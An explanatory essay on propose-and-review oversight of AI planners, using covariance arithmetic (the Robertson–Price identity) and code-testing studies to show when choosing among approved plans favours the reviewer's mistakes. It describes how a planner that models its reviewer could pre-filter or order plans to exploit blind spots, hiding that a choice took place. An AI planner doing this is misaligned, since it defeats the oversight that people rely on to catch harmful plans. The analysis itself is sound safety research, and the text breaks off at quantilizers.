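# When an AI planner's choice among approved plans favours its reviewer's mistakes

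## Plans, reviewers and the choice among approved plans

People can get useful plans from an AI system they don't fully trust if somebody checks each plan before anyone acts on it. Usually, a component called the *planner* proposes plans, and a *reviewer* approves or rejects each one. Someone or something then carries out one of the approved plans. The reviewer may be a person, a group of people or a second AI system.

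An AI assistant can book a trip by drafting several itineraries, letting the traveller reject those with a 4 a.m. connection, and booking one of the rest. If the traveller overlooks a building site next to one of the remaining hotels, they may sleep badly. The same three steps could be used to choose a plan for building a factory or developing a drug, where the planner may know much more than the reviewer and an oversight does far more harm.

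### Drexler's open agency model

The idea of an AI system that shows its plans to a person instead of acting on them is older than today's language models. *Tools versus agents* recounts a distinction that Holden Karnofsky drew in a critique of the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organisation. An "agent" AI works out which action would maximise some quantity and then executes it. A "tool" AI does the same calculation but reports the action instead of executing it, along with its likely intermediate outcomes and other actions that would also score well. If a tool AI were asked to prevent human suffering, it might report both killing everyone and curing all diseases as options, and the person reading the report could reject the first.

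Eric Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* (2023) sets out a fuller design. It contrasts an open agency with the "unitary agent" of much AI safety writing, a single system that has its own goals, forms plans internally (where nobody else may be able to read them) and acts on them. In an open agency, separate components do these jobs. People prompt several generative models with a goal, and the models return a range of plans. Independent critics compare and evaluate the plans. Other AI agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, within a budget and a schedule, while monitoring systems report on progress so that people can revise the plan. Most of the proposed plans are discarded, which Drexler regards as routine.

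Drexler stresses that the architecture describes roles without specifying which systems fill them, so a large and arbitrarily capable model could fill any or all of them. In *Role Architectures* (2023), he adds that two similar roles may require only two different prompts. A planner and its reviewer may therefore be a single model with two sets of instructions.

Drexler's design is meant to be safe even when it uses models that usually do roughly what people intend but occasionally make serious mistakes. It limits the damage by keeping the stakes of any single proposal or evaluation low. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) also argues that collusion between the planner and its critics becomes very hard when the critics are numerous and diverse, can communicate only through narrow channels, and can each foil the collusion by exposing it. That may well be right, but it doesn't address the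 problem at issue here, which is that an entirely honest reviewer with no dealings with the planner can still approve a bad plan by mistake.

A commenter on Drexler's post came closer to the present problem, objecting that mostly well-behaved components don't guarantee a well-behaved whole. Pressures remain in the system, such as towards larger budgets, that none of the components was meant to serve. Another commenter replied that the pressure is against deception, because a deceptive answer stays in the log and people who find it will stop using that model. This reply holds for deceptions that somebody eventually finds, but when a reviewer approves a bad plan and nobody notices, the log entry looks like any other approval.

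Drexler consistently leaves the choice of plan to people. "Choice is a human function", he writes in *Role Architectures*, with AI systems supplying evaluations and explanations. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, his later retrospective, compares the design to the way institutions run large projects, where planning teams generate alternatives and decision-makers compare them and choose. The person choosing still needs some way to pick when several plans pass review, and not everyone who adopts the propose-and-review pattern will leave the choice to a person.

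### What review leaves open

A reviewer who only approves or rejects plans does not rank the approved ones. Suppose a planner submits twenty plans for moving a hospital's patient records to a new computer system, and the reviewer approves twelve. The hospital will carry out only one, and whoever or whatever chooses it is the *selector*. The selector might be the hospital's director, a random number generator, or the planner, which has already studied all twelve.

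The twelve plans make up the *approved pool*. The selector ranks or weights these plans by a *selection criterion*, such as cost, speed or the director's taste. It may always take the top-ranked plan, or it may only give some plans a higher chance of being chosen than others. Picking at random gives every plan the same weight.

Asking for a single plan would not close this gap if the planner can predict the reviewer's verdicts. Suppose it drafts the same twenty plans privately, drops the eight that would fail, and submits its favourite of the twelve that would pass. The reviewer approves it. The hospital gets the same plan it would have got if the reviewer had read all twenty and then let the planner choose, but the reviewer now has no sign that a choice took place. The approved pool therefore has to include plans that *would* pass review as well as plans that did.

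A planner that may resubmit after a rejection doesn't need a model of the reviewer. It can submit plans in its own order of preference until one passes, and that plan will be the one it most prefers of those the reviewer would approve, as long as earlier rejections don't change the reviewer's later verdicts. Predicting approval only lets it avoid the rejections along the way.

The reviewer could instead rank all twenty plans and insist on the one they rate highest. This moves the choice from the planner to the reviewer. But if the planner decided which twenty plans to show out of the hundreds it could have written, it has already made part of the choice.

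### Two ways to count the reviewer's mistakes

A plan is *bad* if the people it is meant to serve would reject it once they fully and correctly understood its consequences, and *sound* otherwise. A *false approval* is a bad plan that the reviewer approved. Two natural measures of how common false approvals are can give very different numbers.

Take a planner that submits 1,200 plans, of which 1,100 are sound and 100 are bad. The reviewer is good but fallible, and gives these verdicts:

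| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound plans | 990 | 110 | 1,100 |
| Bad plans | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| All plans | 1,000 | 200 | 1,200 |

The *false positive rate* is the share of bad plans that the reviewer approves. Here it is 10 out of 100, or 10%. The *false-approval share* is the share of approved plans that are bad, which is 10 out of 1,000, or 1%. Someone who hears that the reviewer "misses one bad plan in ten" could easily conclude that one approved plan in ten is bad, which is ten times the actual share.

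The false positive rate describes the reviewer's handling of bad plans. The false-approval share also depends on what the planner submits and on how many sound plans get through. If a fraction *b* of the submitted plans are bad, and the reviewer approves a fraction *f* of the bad plans and a fraction *s* of the sound ones, then

false-approval share = *bf* / (*bf* + (1 − *b*)*s*).

In the example, *b* is 1/12, *f* is 0.1 and *s* is 0.9, so 1% of the approved plans are bad. Suppose a much worse planner submits 100 sound plans and 1,100 bad ones to the same reviewer, whose approval rates haven't changed. The reviewer then approves 90 sound plans and 110 bad ones, so 55% of the approved plans are bad.

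For the person who has to live with the result, the false-approval share is usually the number to start from, because it is the chance of getting a bad plan if the selector picks at random from the approved pool. In the first example, review lowers the chance that a randomly picked plan is bad from about 8% among all submitted plans to 1% among approved ones.

Few selectors draw at random, though, and the 1% doesn't measure how often the others deliver a bad plan. With the same reviewer and the same 1,000 approved plans, a selector would deliver a bad plan every time if it somehow always picked one of the ten false approvals, and never if it always avoided them.

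### How far wrong, and where

The table treats each verdict as right or wrong, but it often matters how far wrong the reviewer was. *Reviewer error* is the amount by which the reviewer overrates or underrates a plan. Suppose a reviewer scores plans out of ten and approves anything that gets six or more, and a plan that deserves less than six is bad. A plan that deserves a three and gets a seven is a false approval, with an error of plus four. A plan that deserves a seven and gets a nine has an error of plus two, but it is sound, so approving it does no harm. A plan that deserves an eight and gets a five never reaches the pool. Overrating and false approval are related, but a selector could favour overrated plans without favouring bad ones, if the overrated plans it favours are sound.

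Some of a reviewer's errors are random, caused by tiredness or skimming a page. Others recur whenever a certain kind of plan or flaw turns up, and these are the reviewer's *blind spots*. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue about training AI systems on human judgements, starts from a claim by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". In one of its examples, queues take up 95% of a day at a theme park but perhaps 30% of the memory of it. A traveller who judges itineraries by how past trips feel in retrospect will repeatedly overrate plans full of queues.

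One participant in the same dialogue argues that ratings which are slightly off everywhere do little harm, and that the danger comes from regions where people's ratings are wildly different from what they want. A reviewer can have such a region and still be accurate on average. If all ten false approvals in the running example share one flaw, say a backup that nobody tested, the reviewer may be nearly perfect on every other sort of plan but unable to catch that flaw. When mistakes follow a pattern, a selection criterion can favour them, whether by design or by accident.

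### The worry and the reply

A planner that searches a thousand approved plans for its favourite won't necessarily choose one that its reviewer approved by mistake, but there is some reason to worry that it will. The pool contains such plans, and a capable planner may examine each plan more closely than the reviewer did. The plans approved by mistake also share a feature, which is that they look better than they are.

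That last step doesn't follow, because searching hard for plans with some quality finds plans with that quality, which may or may not be bad more often than the rest of the pool. Suppose the selector picks at random from the hundred cheapest of the 1,000 approved plans. If cost has nothing to do with the reviewer's mistakes, about one of those hundred will be bad, and the risk stays at roughly 1%. But suppose the bad plans are bad because they skip an inspection that the reviewer forgot to look for. Skipping it saves money, so perhaps eight of the ten false approvals are among the hundred cheapest plans, and the risk is now 8%. If the bad plans happened to be expensive, the hundred cheapest might include none of them, and choosing by cost would be safer than drawing at random from all 1,000.

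The rise from 1% to 8% is *enrichment*, an increase in the chance that the chosen plan is a false approval, compared with a random draw from the same approved pool. The pool has to be the same so that the comparison isolates the effect of the choice among approved plans. When a worse planner pushes the false-approval share up to 55%, the problem is serious, but that choice didn't cause it.

Choosing among approved plans adds risk only if the selection criterion is correlated with the reviewer's mistakes. More exactly, there must be a positive covariance between the weight a plan receives and whether it is bad. This doesn't require intent. The selector that picked cheap plans wasn't trying to exploit the missing inspection and needn't have known about it. Even an extremely capable selector can search the pool thoroughly without making a bad choice more likely, if what it searches for is unrelated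 to what the reviewer missed.

Which approved plan is chosen then depends on the selector. It may be indifferent to the reviewer's mistakes, picking at random or by an unrelated quality. It may share the reviewer's judgement, ranking the approved plans by much the same standards the reviewer used to approve them. A selector with goals the reviewer would not endorse ranks plans by how well they serve those goals. A selector that models the reviewer predicts how the reviewer will judge each plan, including where that judgement will be wrong, and can use the prediction when choosing.

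## The covariance that decides whether selection adds bad plans

A few lines of algebra show why the covariance between a plan's weight and its badness determines whether choosing among approved plans adds risk. They also show how much risk it adds.

### From weights to a chance

The plans in the approved pool are numbered from 1 to *N*. Each plan has a value *F*, which is 1 if the plan is a false approval and 0 if it is sound, and a weight *w*, which the selector assigns. Weights are never negative, and a plan's chance of being chosen is proportional to its weight. A random draw from the whole pool gives every plan the same weight. A selector that draws at random from its 100 top-ranked plans gives each of those a weight of 1 and every other plan a weight of 0.

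The chance that the selector picks a bad plan is the total weight of the bad plans divided by the total weight of all the plans. Multiplying each *w* by its *F* wipes out the sound plans and keeps the bad ones, so after dividing top and bottom by *N*,

chance of a bad plan = mean(*wF*) / mean(*w*).

The covariance of two quantities is the mean of their product minus the product of their means. It is positive if the two tend to be high together, and negative if one tends to be high where the other is low:

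Cov(*w*, *F*) = mean(*wF*) − mean(*w*) × mean(*F*).

Solving this for mean(*wF*) and putting the result into the line above gives

chance of a bad plan = mean(*F*) + Cov(*w*, *F*) / mean(*w*).

The false-approval share, mean(*F*), is the risk from a random draw. The remaining term, Cov(*w*, *F*) / mean(*w*), is the *selection term*, the amount by which the selector's preferences change that risk.

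Take again the pool of 1,000 approved plans with ten false approvals, and a selector that draws at random from its 100 favourites. The mean of *F* is 0.01 and the mean of *w* is 0.1. Suppose one of the ten false approvals is among the favourites. Only that plan has both a weight of 1 and an *F* of 1, so the mean of *wF* is 0.001. The product of the two means is also 0.001, so the covariance is zero. The chance of drawing a false approval stays at 1%, which matches a direct count of one among the 100 favourites.

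Now suppose six of the ten are among the favourites. The mean of *wF* is 0.006, so the covariance is 0.005. Dividing by the mean weight of 0.1 gives a selection term of 0.05, and the chance rises to 6%, which matches the direct count of six in a hundred.

The raw size of the covariance is a poor guide to how much selection raises the risk, since a covariance of only 0.005 can go with a sixfold rise. Comparing average weights is easier. Because *F* is always 0 or 1, the covariance is positive exactly when bad plans have a higher average weight than sound plans. Selection multiplies the risk by the bad plans' average weight divided by the pool's average weight. In this example, six of the ten bad plans have a weight of 1 and the other four have a weight of 0, so their average is 0.6. The pool's average is 0.1, so the risk rises sixfold.

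### The Robertson–Price identity

Evolutionary biologists call this formula the Robertson–Price identity. Selection changes the average of a trait by the covariance between that trait and relative fitness, which is an individual's survival or reproduction divided by the population's average. If heavier nestlings survive more often, the survivors' average weight exceeds that of all the nestlings by exactly this covariance.

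For plans, the trait is *F* and relative fitness is *w* divided by its mean. Hajduk, Walling and colleagues (2020), in *The ‘algebra of evolution’*, recount that the geneticist Alan Robertson and George Price reached the result at about the same time, Robertson while working out how farm animals respond to breeding. Price (1970) was mainly interested in gene frequencies, but he noted that the formula also applies where there are no genes. For example, if students with higher IQs are more likely to pass a course, the formula gives the difference in mean IQ between those who start and those who finish. The course only removes students, much as a selector passes over most of an approved pool.

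Many selectors take only the plan they rank highest. Price (1995), in *The Nature of Selection*, written around 1971, treats picking a single book from a bookcase as selection like any other, with an amount of 1 for that book and 0 for the rest. For these selectors, the formula gives 100% if the top plan is bad and 0% if it isn't, which doesn't help anyone who doesn't yet know which plan will come top. They can instead let *w* be each plan's probability of coming top, and the formula then gives the risk before the choice is made. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, takes the same step for evolution, replacing an animal's realised fitness with its expected fitness to remove the effects of luck.

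### Positive, zero and negative

If the covariance is positive, the selector enriches false approvals. If it is zero, the risk stays where a random draw would put it.

When the covariance is negative, selection lowers the risk. Suppose all ten false approvals rely on a backup that nobody tested, and a hospital director likes plans with long testing periods. Her 100 favourites may well include none of the ten. If so, the covariance is −0.001, the selection term is minus one percentage point, and the risk falls to zero.

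A good reviewer leaves little for a protective selector to improve on, since the risk can fall by at most the false-approval share.

Choosing plans for some other quality can also favour bad plans if the two tend to occur together, as they did when the cheap plans were the ones that skipped an inspection. Price describes a prospector who picks rock samples for their visible gold. If silver tends to occur in the same mineral, the samples will be rich in silver too, although silver is hard to recognise and played no part in the choice.

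A trait needn't cause the success that goes with it, either. Hajduk and colleagues analysed 3,808 nestlings of a small Australian bird, the superb fairy-wren, over 26 breeding seasons. Heavier nestlings were more likely to survive their first four weeks out of the nest. But they found no sign that genes for greater weight went with better survival, which suggests that something other than weight, perhaps the time of hatching, made nestlings both heavy and likely to live. The average weight of that year's survivors is the same whatever the cause, but the cause matters a great deal for predicting what will happen next year. Similarly, if a selector's favourite plans in one pool are often bad, that shows the risk in that pool, but the risk in the next pool may be different.

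*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) applied the same covariance to reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to give answers that earn a reward. It began with a toy model that chose among 16 responses to each of 512 prompts. Some responses had a trait that the reward ignored. The trait spread when it tended to accompany good responses and became rarer when it tended to accompany poor ones.

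They then trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with an answer that another person had supposedly suggested, and the reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. When they were right 10% or 25% of the time (25% is chance with four options), they had almost no effect on its answers by the end. Agreement spread without being rewarded directly because, in some of the training runs, agreeing went together with being correct.

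Soubki and colleagues added up the covariances from each training step and accounted for the change in the model's behaviour to within about three percentage points. This result checks their measurements, because the identity always holds. They describe the method as a way to account for past changes, not to forecast a training run. A selector that chooses once from a finished pool is a simpler case because it involves only one step.

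### How picky the selector is

Survey statisticians use the same formula to measure how far the people who answered a survey differ from the whole population. *Sampling techniques for big data analysis in finite population inference* (2018) gives the error in a sample average as the covariance between being in the sample and the answer given, divided by the share of the population in the sample. For a selector with 100 favourites out of 1,000 plans, that share is 0.1, which is also the mean weight.

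The statistician Xiao-Li Meng split this error into three factors, which appear in *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023). For a selector that draws at random from *n* favourites out of *N* approved plans, the split is

selection term = correlation of *w* and *F* × √((*N* − *n*)/*n*) × standard deviation of *F*.

The correlation is the covariance rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. The standard deviation measures how much *F* varies across the pool, and with ten bad plans in 1,000 it is about 0.1. The middle factor grows as the selector narrows its choice to fewer plans. With a correlation of only 0.05, the risk is about 1.5% if the selector draws from its top 500 plans, 2.5% if it draws from its top 100, and 6% if it draws from its top ten. In practice the correlation may well change as the list shrinks, so these figures are not a general rule.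 They do show that a correlation too weak to notice in a large sample can matter when the selector draws from only a few plans.

That correlation is also hard to measure. The survey statisticians can't estimate it from the people who answered, because it depends on how those people differ from the people who didn't. Similarly, an auditor who checks only the plans that a selector chose can find out how many are bad, but can't tell whether the selector favoured bad plans or the approved pool had just as high a proportion of them. The auditor also has to check some of the approved plans that weren't chosen.

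### Bad plans, overrated plans and harmful plans

The identity holds for any number attached to a plan. Frank (1997), in *The Price Equation, Fisher's Fundamental Theorem, Kin Selection, and Causal Analysis*, even suggests applying it to the cash flow of businesses competing for market share. So one could replace *F* with the size of the reviewer's error, or with the harm that a plan would do. People easily mistake one of these quantities for another, but one can rise while another falls.

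The reviewer from earlier scores plans out of ten and approves anything with a six or more. Suppose the ten bad plans in the pool each deserve a four but got a seven, an error of three points. Another 200 plans are sound but overrated by two points, and the reviewer scored the remaining 790 correctly. The average error in the pool is 0.43 points.

A selector that favours polished writing might have 100 favourites consisting of one bad plan, 60 overrated sound plans and 39 correctly scored ones. Their average error is 1.23 points, nearly three times the pool's, but the chance of a bad plan is still 1%. A second selector's 100 favourites might include six bad plans, 12 overrated sound plans and 82 correctly scored ones. Their average error is 0.42 points, slightly below the pool's, but the chance of a bad plan is 6%. An experiment that measures how overrated a selector's choices are therefore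 does not show how often they are bad.

Harm can come apart from both. Let *H* be the harm that a plan would do, counting only harm that makes a plan bad, so that *H* is zero for sound plans. Then

expected harm = mean(*H*) + Cov(*w*, *H*) / mean(*w*).

Suppose nine of the ten false approvals would each take the hospital's patient records offline for one day, and the tenth would do so for 91 days. A random draw from the pool has an expected loss of 0.1 days. A selector with exactly one of the ten among its 100 favourites has a 1% chance of choosing a bad plan, the same as a random draw, whichever one it is. If it is one of the nine milder plans, the expected loss is 0.01 days. If it is the tenth, the covariance of *w* and *H* is 0.081, the selection term is 0.81 days, and the expected loss is 0.91 days, about nine times that of a random draw.

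Ultimately, people usually care about expected harm, which depends on how often the selector picks a bad plan and how bad those plans are. Drexler's approach of keeping the stakes of each proposal low limits how bad they can be. If no approved plan could take the records offline for more than two days, a 1% chance of picking a bad plan would mean at most 0.02 days offline on average, whatever the selector preferred.

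### What "only" takes for granted

Choosing among approved plans adds false approvals only if the covariance is positive. This is true by arithmetic, so no experiment could refute it, but it can still be useful. Gardner reports that some critics of Price's equation have likened it to the footballers' joke that a team wins by scoring more goals than its opponents. He replies that a child learning the game needs to know exactly that. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, uses the equation to bring natural selection and the training of neural networks into one framework, and he also stresses that the result isn't an empirical hypothesis.

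Gardner's reply also seems right for plans, within limits. Anyone who calls a selector dangerous has to give a reason to think it favours bad plans over sound ones. The identity can't supply that reason or rule one out.

The word "only" is also correct only under certain premises, one of which is that the covariance is calculated *within the approved pool*. A quality may be unrelated to badness among the 1,200 submitted plans but related to it among the 1,000 approved ones, because the reviewer rejects some kinds of plans more often than others.

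The next premise is that people get the plan the reviewer approved. Price's full equation has a second part, which biologists call transmission, for traits that change between parent and offspring. Plans can change too. If Δ*F* is the change in a plan's *F* between approval and execution, then

chance of a bad outcome = mean(*F*) + Cov(*w*, *F*) / mean(*w*) + mean(*w*Δ*F*) / mean(*w*).

Suppose one of a selector's 100 favourite plans is bad, so the covariance is zero. If the system that carries out the plan takes shortcuts that would turn four of the 99 sound favourites into bad ones, the risk rises to 5%. The selector did not cause the extra four percentage points, and a better choice criterion might not remove them.

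The remaining premise is that the pool is fixed, because anything that changes which plans are in it can change mean(*F*).

### Risk that comes from what the planner writes

A planner can raise mean(*F*) without submitting more bad plans. Suppose the reviewer rejects 90% of ordinary bad plans but passes 80% of those whose only flaw is an untested backup. If the bad plans in the running example are all ordinary ones, 1% of the approved plans are bad, as before. A second planner submits the same number of sound plans and the same number of bad ones, but the only flaw in each of its 100 bad plans is an untested backup. The reviewer now approves 80 bad plans along with the 990 sound ones, so even if the planner favours none of the approved plans and picks one at random, it picks a bad plan 7.5% of the time.

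So the false positive rate depends on both the planner and the reviewer. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026), a mathematical analysis of AI systems that check other systems' outputs, models this by giving each output its own chance of being wrongly approved. A checker can be excellent at catching random errors and still pass many of the errors that the generator it checks tends to make. Tests of a reviewer should therefore use the planner's own bad plans, since flaws that someone else invented may be much easier to spot.

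Experiments with language models suggest that better planners can make this worse. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), models of differing ability produced answers and other models checked them. Weak generators often contradicted themselves, which made their wrong answers easy to reject. Strong generators reasoned consistently from an early mistake to a wrong conclusion, and the checkers were more likely to accept it. A stronger planner presumably also makes fewer mistakes, so the overall effect could go either way. For example, if it submitted 50 bad plans instead of 100 among its 1,200, and the reviewer passed 40% of them instead of 10%, the false-approval share would rise from 1% to about 1.9%.

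The planner's mix of plans and the selector's preferences can have opposite effects on the share of bad plans chosen. In the last row below, the selector draws from the 107 plans it favours most, a tenth of the second planner's pool, and two of them are bad.

| Planner's bad plans | Selector | Bad plans in the pool | Selection term | Chance of a bad plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Random draw | 1% | 0 | 1% |
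| Ordinary | Favours false approvals | 1% | +5 points | 6% |
| Untested backup | Random draw | 7.5% | 0 | 7.5% |
| Untested backup | Avoids false approvals | 7.5% | −5.6 points | 1.9% |

The line between generating plans and selecting them is partly a matter of definition. Suppose a planner privately drafts 1,000 plans that would all pass review, ten of them bad, and submits its 100 favourites, six of them bad. The reviewer approves all 100, and the hospital picks one at random. If the pool is the 100 submitted plans, the false-approval share is 6% and the selection term is zero. If the pool is the 1,000 drafts, the share is 1% and the selection term is five points. The hospital's risk of picking a bad plan is 6% either way. Counting the drafts, as the definition of the approved pool already does, correctly attributes the five points to the planner's preferences.

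This way of counting requires more than one draft. If a planner writes one plan from start to finish without weighing alternatives, the pool contains only that plan. The covariance is then zero whatever the planner's goals, and all of the risk lies in the plan it wrote.

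## A selector indifferent to the reviewer's mistakes

Within the approved pool, a *neutral selector* gives the average false approval the same chance of being chosen as the average sound plan. The covariance between weight and badness is then zero, so the risk is the same as with a random draw.

A neutral selector can still have strong preferences. For example, a hospital director who always picks the plan with the shortest title is neutral if title length is unrelated to whether a plan's backups are untested. Neutrality doesn't make her choice safe, because many of the approved plans may be bad.

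Neutrality is hard to recognise from a single pool. If titles are irrelevant and ten of the 1,000 plans are bad, the 100 plans with the shortest titles contain one false approval on average, but exactly one only about 39% of the time. They contain none about 35% of the time and two or more about 26% of the time.

### Four ways to choose

A random draw is neutral by construction, as long as nobody repeats it until they like the result.

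Taking the first plan that passes review can amount to the same thing. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), a mathematical study of how to choose among a model's answers, proves this by giving each candidate a random arrival time, which makes the earliest accepted candidate equally likely to be any of the accepted ones.

The proof only works if the order in which plans arrive is unrelated to their quality. A language model that answers the same prompt afresh each time meets this condition, but a planner that submits its favourites first does not. A planner that keeps revising a rejected plan may also fail it, since each revision can fix a flaw the reviewer noticed and keep one the reviewer missed.

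Whether a rule that picks the cheapest or fastest plan is neutral depends on what makes plans cheap or fast, so nobody can tell from the rule alone.

### Programs that pass their tests

Computer code is convenient for studying the first-to-pass rule, because people can check a program far more thoroughly than its reviewer did. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had language models write programs for the same task repeatedly. The reviewer was a set of unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare its output with the right answer.

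Stroebl and colleagues used two collections of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. The original tests are limited, so some wrong programs pass. Other researchers had since written much fuller tests for both collections, and Stroebl and colleagues used these to check which of the passing programs were correct. Most models wrote 200 programs for each HumanEval task and at least 50 for each MBPP task.

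In one task, a program had to return the positive numbers in a list. One model's program also cut off everything after the decimal point in each number. It passed the original tests, which contained only whole numbers, but failed the fuller ones.

The less often a model wrote a correct program in a single attempt, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong (the false-approval share). This relationship was close to linear across several model families.

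The fuller tests can miss mistakes too. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) describes a program that passed every test in a programming benchmark but failed on a new input generated by an AI verifier. Stroebl and colleagues assumed that programs passing the fuller tests were correct, and they point out that the gaps they found would be larger if some were wrong.

Their term "false positive rate" can mislead, because it means the share of passing programs that are wrong, or the false-approval share. Iyengar used their HumanEval data for 17 models to measure the share of wrong programs that pass. This share *rises* with ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small early model, to 31% for GPT-4o, the strongest model in the original study.

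Both results can be true because strong models write far fewer wrong programs. Suppose the weak model writes a correct program in 10% of its attempts and the strong one in 85%, and the tests pass every correct program. With Iyengar's figures, about 12% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with about 5% of the strong model's.

A reviewer that gives scores may be able to correct for a stronger planner. Iyengar compared how 19 reward models, which are trained to score answers, scored wrong answers from a large and a small Llama model. For 16 of the 19, the large model's wrong answers passed a fixed threshold more often. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the large model's wrong answers passed more often for only nine of the 19, which is what chance would give. Tests that a program either passes or fails can't be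 corrected this way, because they have no threshold to reset.

### A limit that more attempts can't lift

Suppose 80% of a weak model's passing programs are correct, and a strong model gets 85% of tasks right at the first attempt. The weak model can't catch up by trying more often, because more attempts make it more likely that some program passes but don't change the share of passing programs that are correct. Stroebl and colleagues found that several weaker models couldn't match GPT-4o's first-attempt accuracy, even with unlimited attempts.

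Iyengar gives an exact formula for a single task. Let *a* be the chance that an attempt is correct and passes, and *s* the chance that it passes at all. If the selector picks at random among the passing answers after *N* attempts, then

chance of a correct answer = (*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*).

The first factor is one minus the false-approval share and doesn't contain *N*. The second factor is the chance that at least one attempt passes, and it approaches 1 as *N* grows.

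Take a difficult task on which 13% of attempts are correct and another 22% are wrong but pass the tests. With five attempts, the user gets a correct program 33% of the time, and with ten, 37%. Further attempts add almost nothing, so the other 63% of the time the user still gets a wrong program that passed its tests.

If false approvals did no harm, a user could still keep trying indefinitely. Stroebl and colleagues therefore gave one point for each correct program, deducted between zero and eight points for each false approval, and gave a score of zero if nothing passed. They did not deduct points for computing time.

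When the penalty for a false approval was four points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models the researchers plotted. Across the settings they tried, it was often below ten, and with a large enough penalty it was zero. The Code Llama and Command models were exceptions. For them, false approvals became more common only slowly as the number of attempts grew, so the best number was much higher, especially when the penalty was small. The researchers couldn't explain the difference.

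### Why false approvals rise with more attempts

False approvals become more common as attempts continue, even though each attempt is independent of the ones before it and the tests don't get more lenient. This happens because easy tasks drop out early. A model usually solves them within a few attempts, so the tasks that need many attempts are mostly hard ones, where more of the programs that pass are wrong.

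Stroebl and colleagues built a small model of this with two kinds of task, using values they measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. On easy tasks, which make up 58% of the total, 87% of attempts are correct. On hard tasks, 13% are. The tests pass every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones, whichever kind of task it is. These values give the following percentages:

| Attempt | Hard tasks among those with nothing passed yet | Wrong programs among those passing at this attempt |
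|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 16% |
| 2 | 83% | 42% |
| 3 | 97% | 58% |
| 4 | over 99% | 62% |

At the first attempt, a correct program is about five times as likely as a false approval. At the second it is only 1.4 times as likely, and at the third a false approval is more likely. Stopping after two attempts is best if a false approval does as much harm as a correct program does good, but making no attempts is best if it does ten times as much harm.

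Among programs that pass, the first-to-pass rule favours neither correct nor wrong ones. However many attempts the model makes, about 4% of the passing programs are wrong on any easy task, and about 63% are wrong on any hard task. More attempts raise the overall share of wrong programs only because they bring in more answers to hard tasks.

A fair test of a selector compares its choice with a random draw from the approved plans *for the same task*. An auditor who instead pools the passing programs from all tasks could easily conclude, wrongly, that the first-to-pass rule favours bad programs. If the model writes the same number of programs for every task, about 16% of all its passing programs are bad, but a user who takes the first passing program for every task, with no limit on attempts, gets a bad one 28% of the time. The rates differ because easy tasks supply most of the passing programs,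 while the user needs one program for each task, easy or hard.

False approvals can even look helpful if nobody counts the harm they do. In simulations with an imperfect verifier, *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) found that some false approvals helped a method that otherwise kept working on hard problems to solve more problems at intermediate budgets. When the verifier passed a wrong answer to a hard problem, the method gave up on that problem sooner and used the remaining attempts on others.

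### Adding more reviewers

A neutral selector doesn't change the share of false approvals, so the only way to reduce the risk is to improve the pool of approved plans. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) reaches a related theoretical conclusion, that how far repeated sampling falls short depends on both the generator's range of answers and the verifier's pattern of errors.

Asking more reviewers can improve the pool, but it doesn't always. Iyengar used verdicts from eight language models acting as judges, and compared one verdict from a randomly chosen judge with the majority of nine such verdicts. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the majority vote cut the average false-approval share from about 43% to 36%. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the share stayed at about 28%.

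The judges made too many of the same mistakes on the mathematics problems. A third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight judges, and a majority vote approves such answers more often than a single judge does.

### Cost and speed as hidden correlates

Choosing by price can favour bad plans even though it looks neutral, as in the earlier example of the skipped inspection. The effect may be milder than in that example. Suppose the hospital's cheapest 100 plans include four of the ten false approvals, because those four skip a safety check. A random draw from the 100 then has a 4% chance of picking a bad plan.

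If price were irrelevant, the cheapest 100 would include four or more of the ten only about 1% of the time, so someone who found four could be fairly confident that price isn't neutral. Finding two would be very weak evidence, because chance would produce two or more about a quarter of the time.

Price can also stop being neutral because of how the reviewer works, even if bad plans are no cheaper than sound ones. Suppose half of the 1,100 sound plans submitted are cheap, and so are half of the 100 bad ones. The reviewer reads expensive plans very carefully and skims cheap ones, so one of the 50 expensive bad plans gets through and nine of the 50 cheap ones do. If 90% of the sound plans pass in both groups, the approved pool looks like this:

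| | Sound | Bad | Share that is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap plans | 495 | 9 | 1.8% |
| Expensive plans | 495 | 1 | 0.2% |
| All approved plans | 990 | 10 | 1.0% |

A selector that draws from the cheap half nearly doubles the risk, even though price and badness are unrelated among the submitted plans.

Selecting for speed could raise or lower the risk. When Stroebl and colleagues examined ten of the false approvals in their study, they found some that were inefficient, including one with a loop so slow on large inputs that it ran out of time. A selector that timed the passing programs on large inputs and kept the fastest would avoid programs like that. But most of the false approvals came from faulty logic or from unusual inputs that the program didn't handle, such as an empty list. Leaving out the code that handles such inputs could well make a program slightly faster. In the hospital's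 case, skipping the trial run makes a plan faster to carry out but also dangerous.

A selector that preferred tidy code would probably pick fewer bad programs than a random draw. Stroebl and colleagues asked models to follow rules about naming, line length and comments, and found that wrongly approved programs broke these rules more often than correct programs did, for every model and rule they tested. However, hard tasks might produce both messier code and more mistakes. If so, the link would be weaker when the selector chooses among programs for a single task.

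### Quantilizers

Someone who doesn't know which qualities correlate with the reviewer's mistakes can still limit the damage by leaving part of the choice to chance. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed a version of this idea in a paper she presented in 2016 and called the selector a *quantilizer*.

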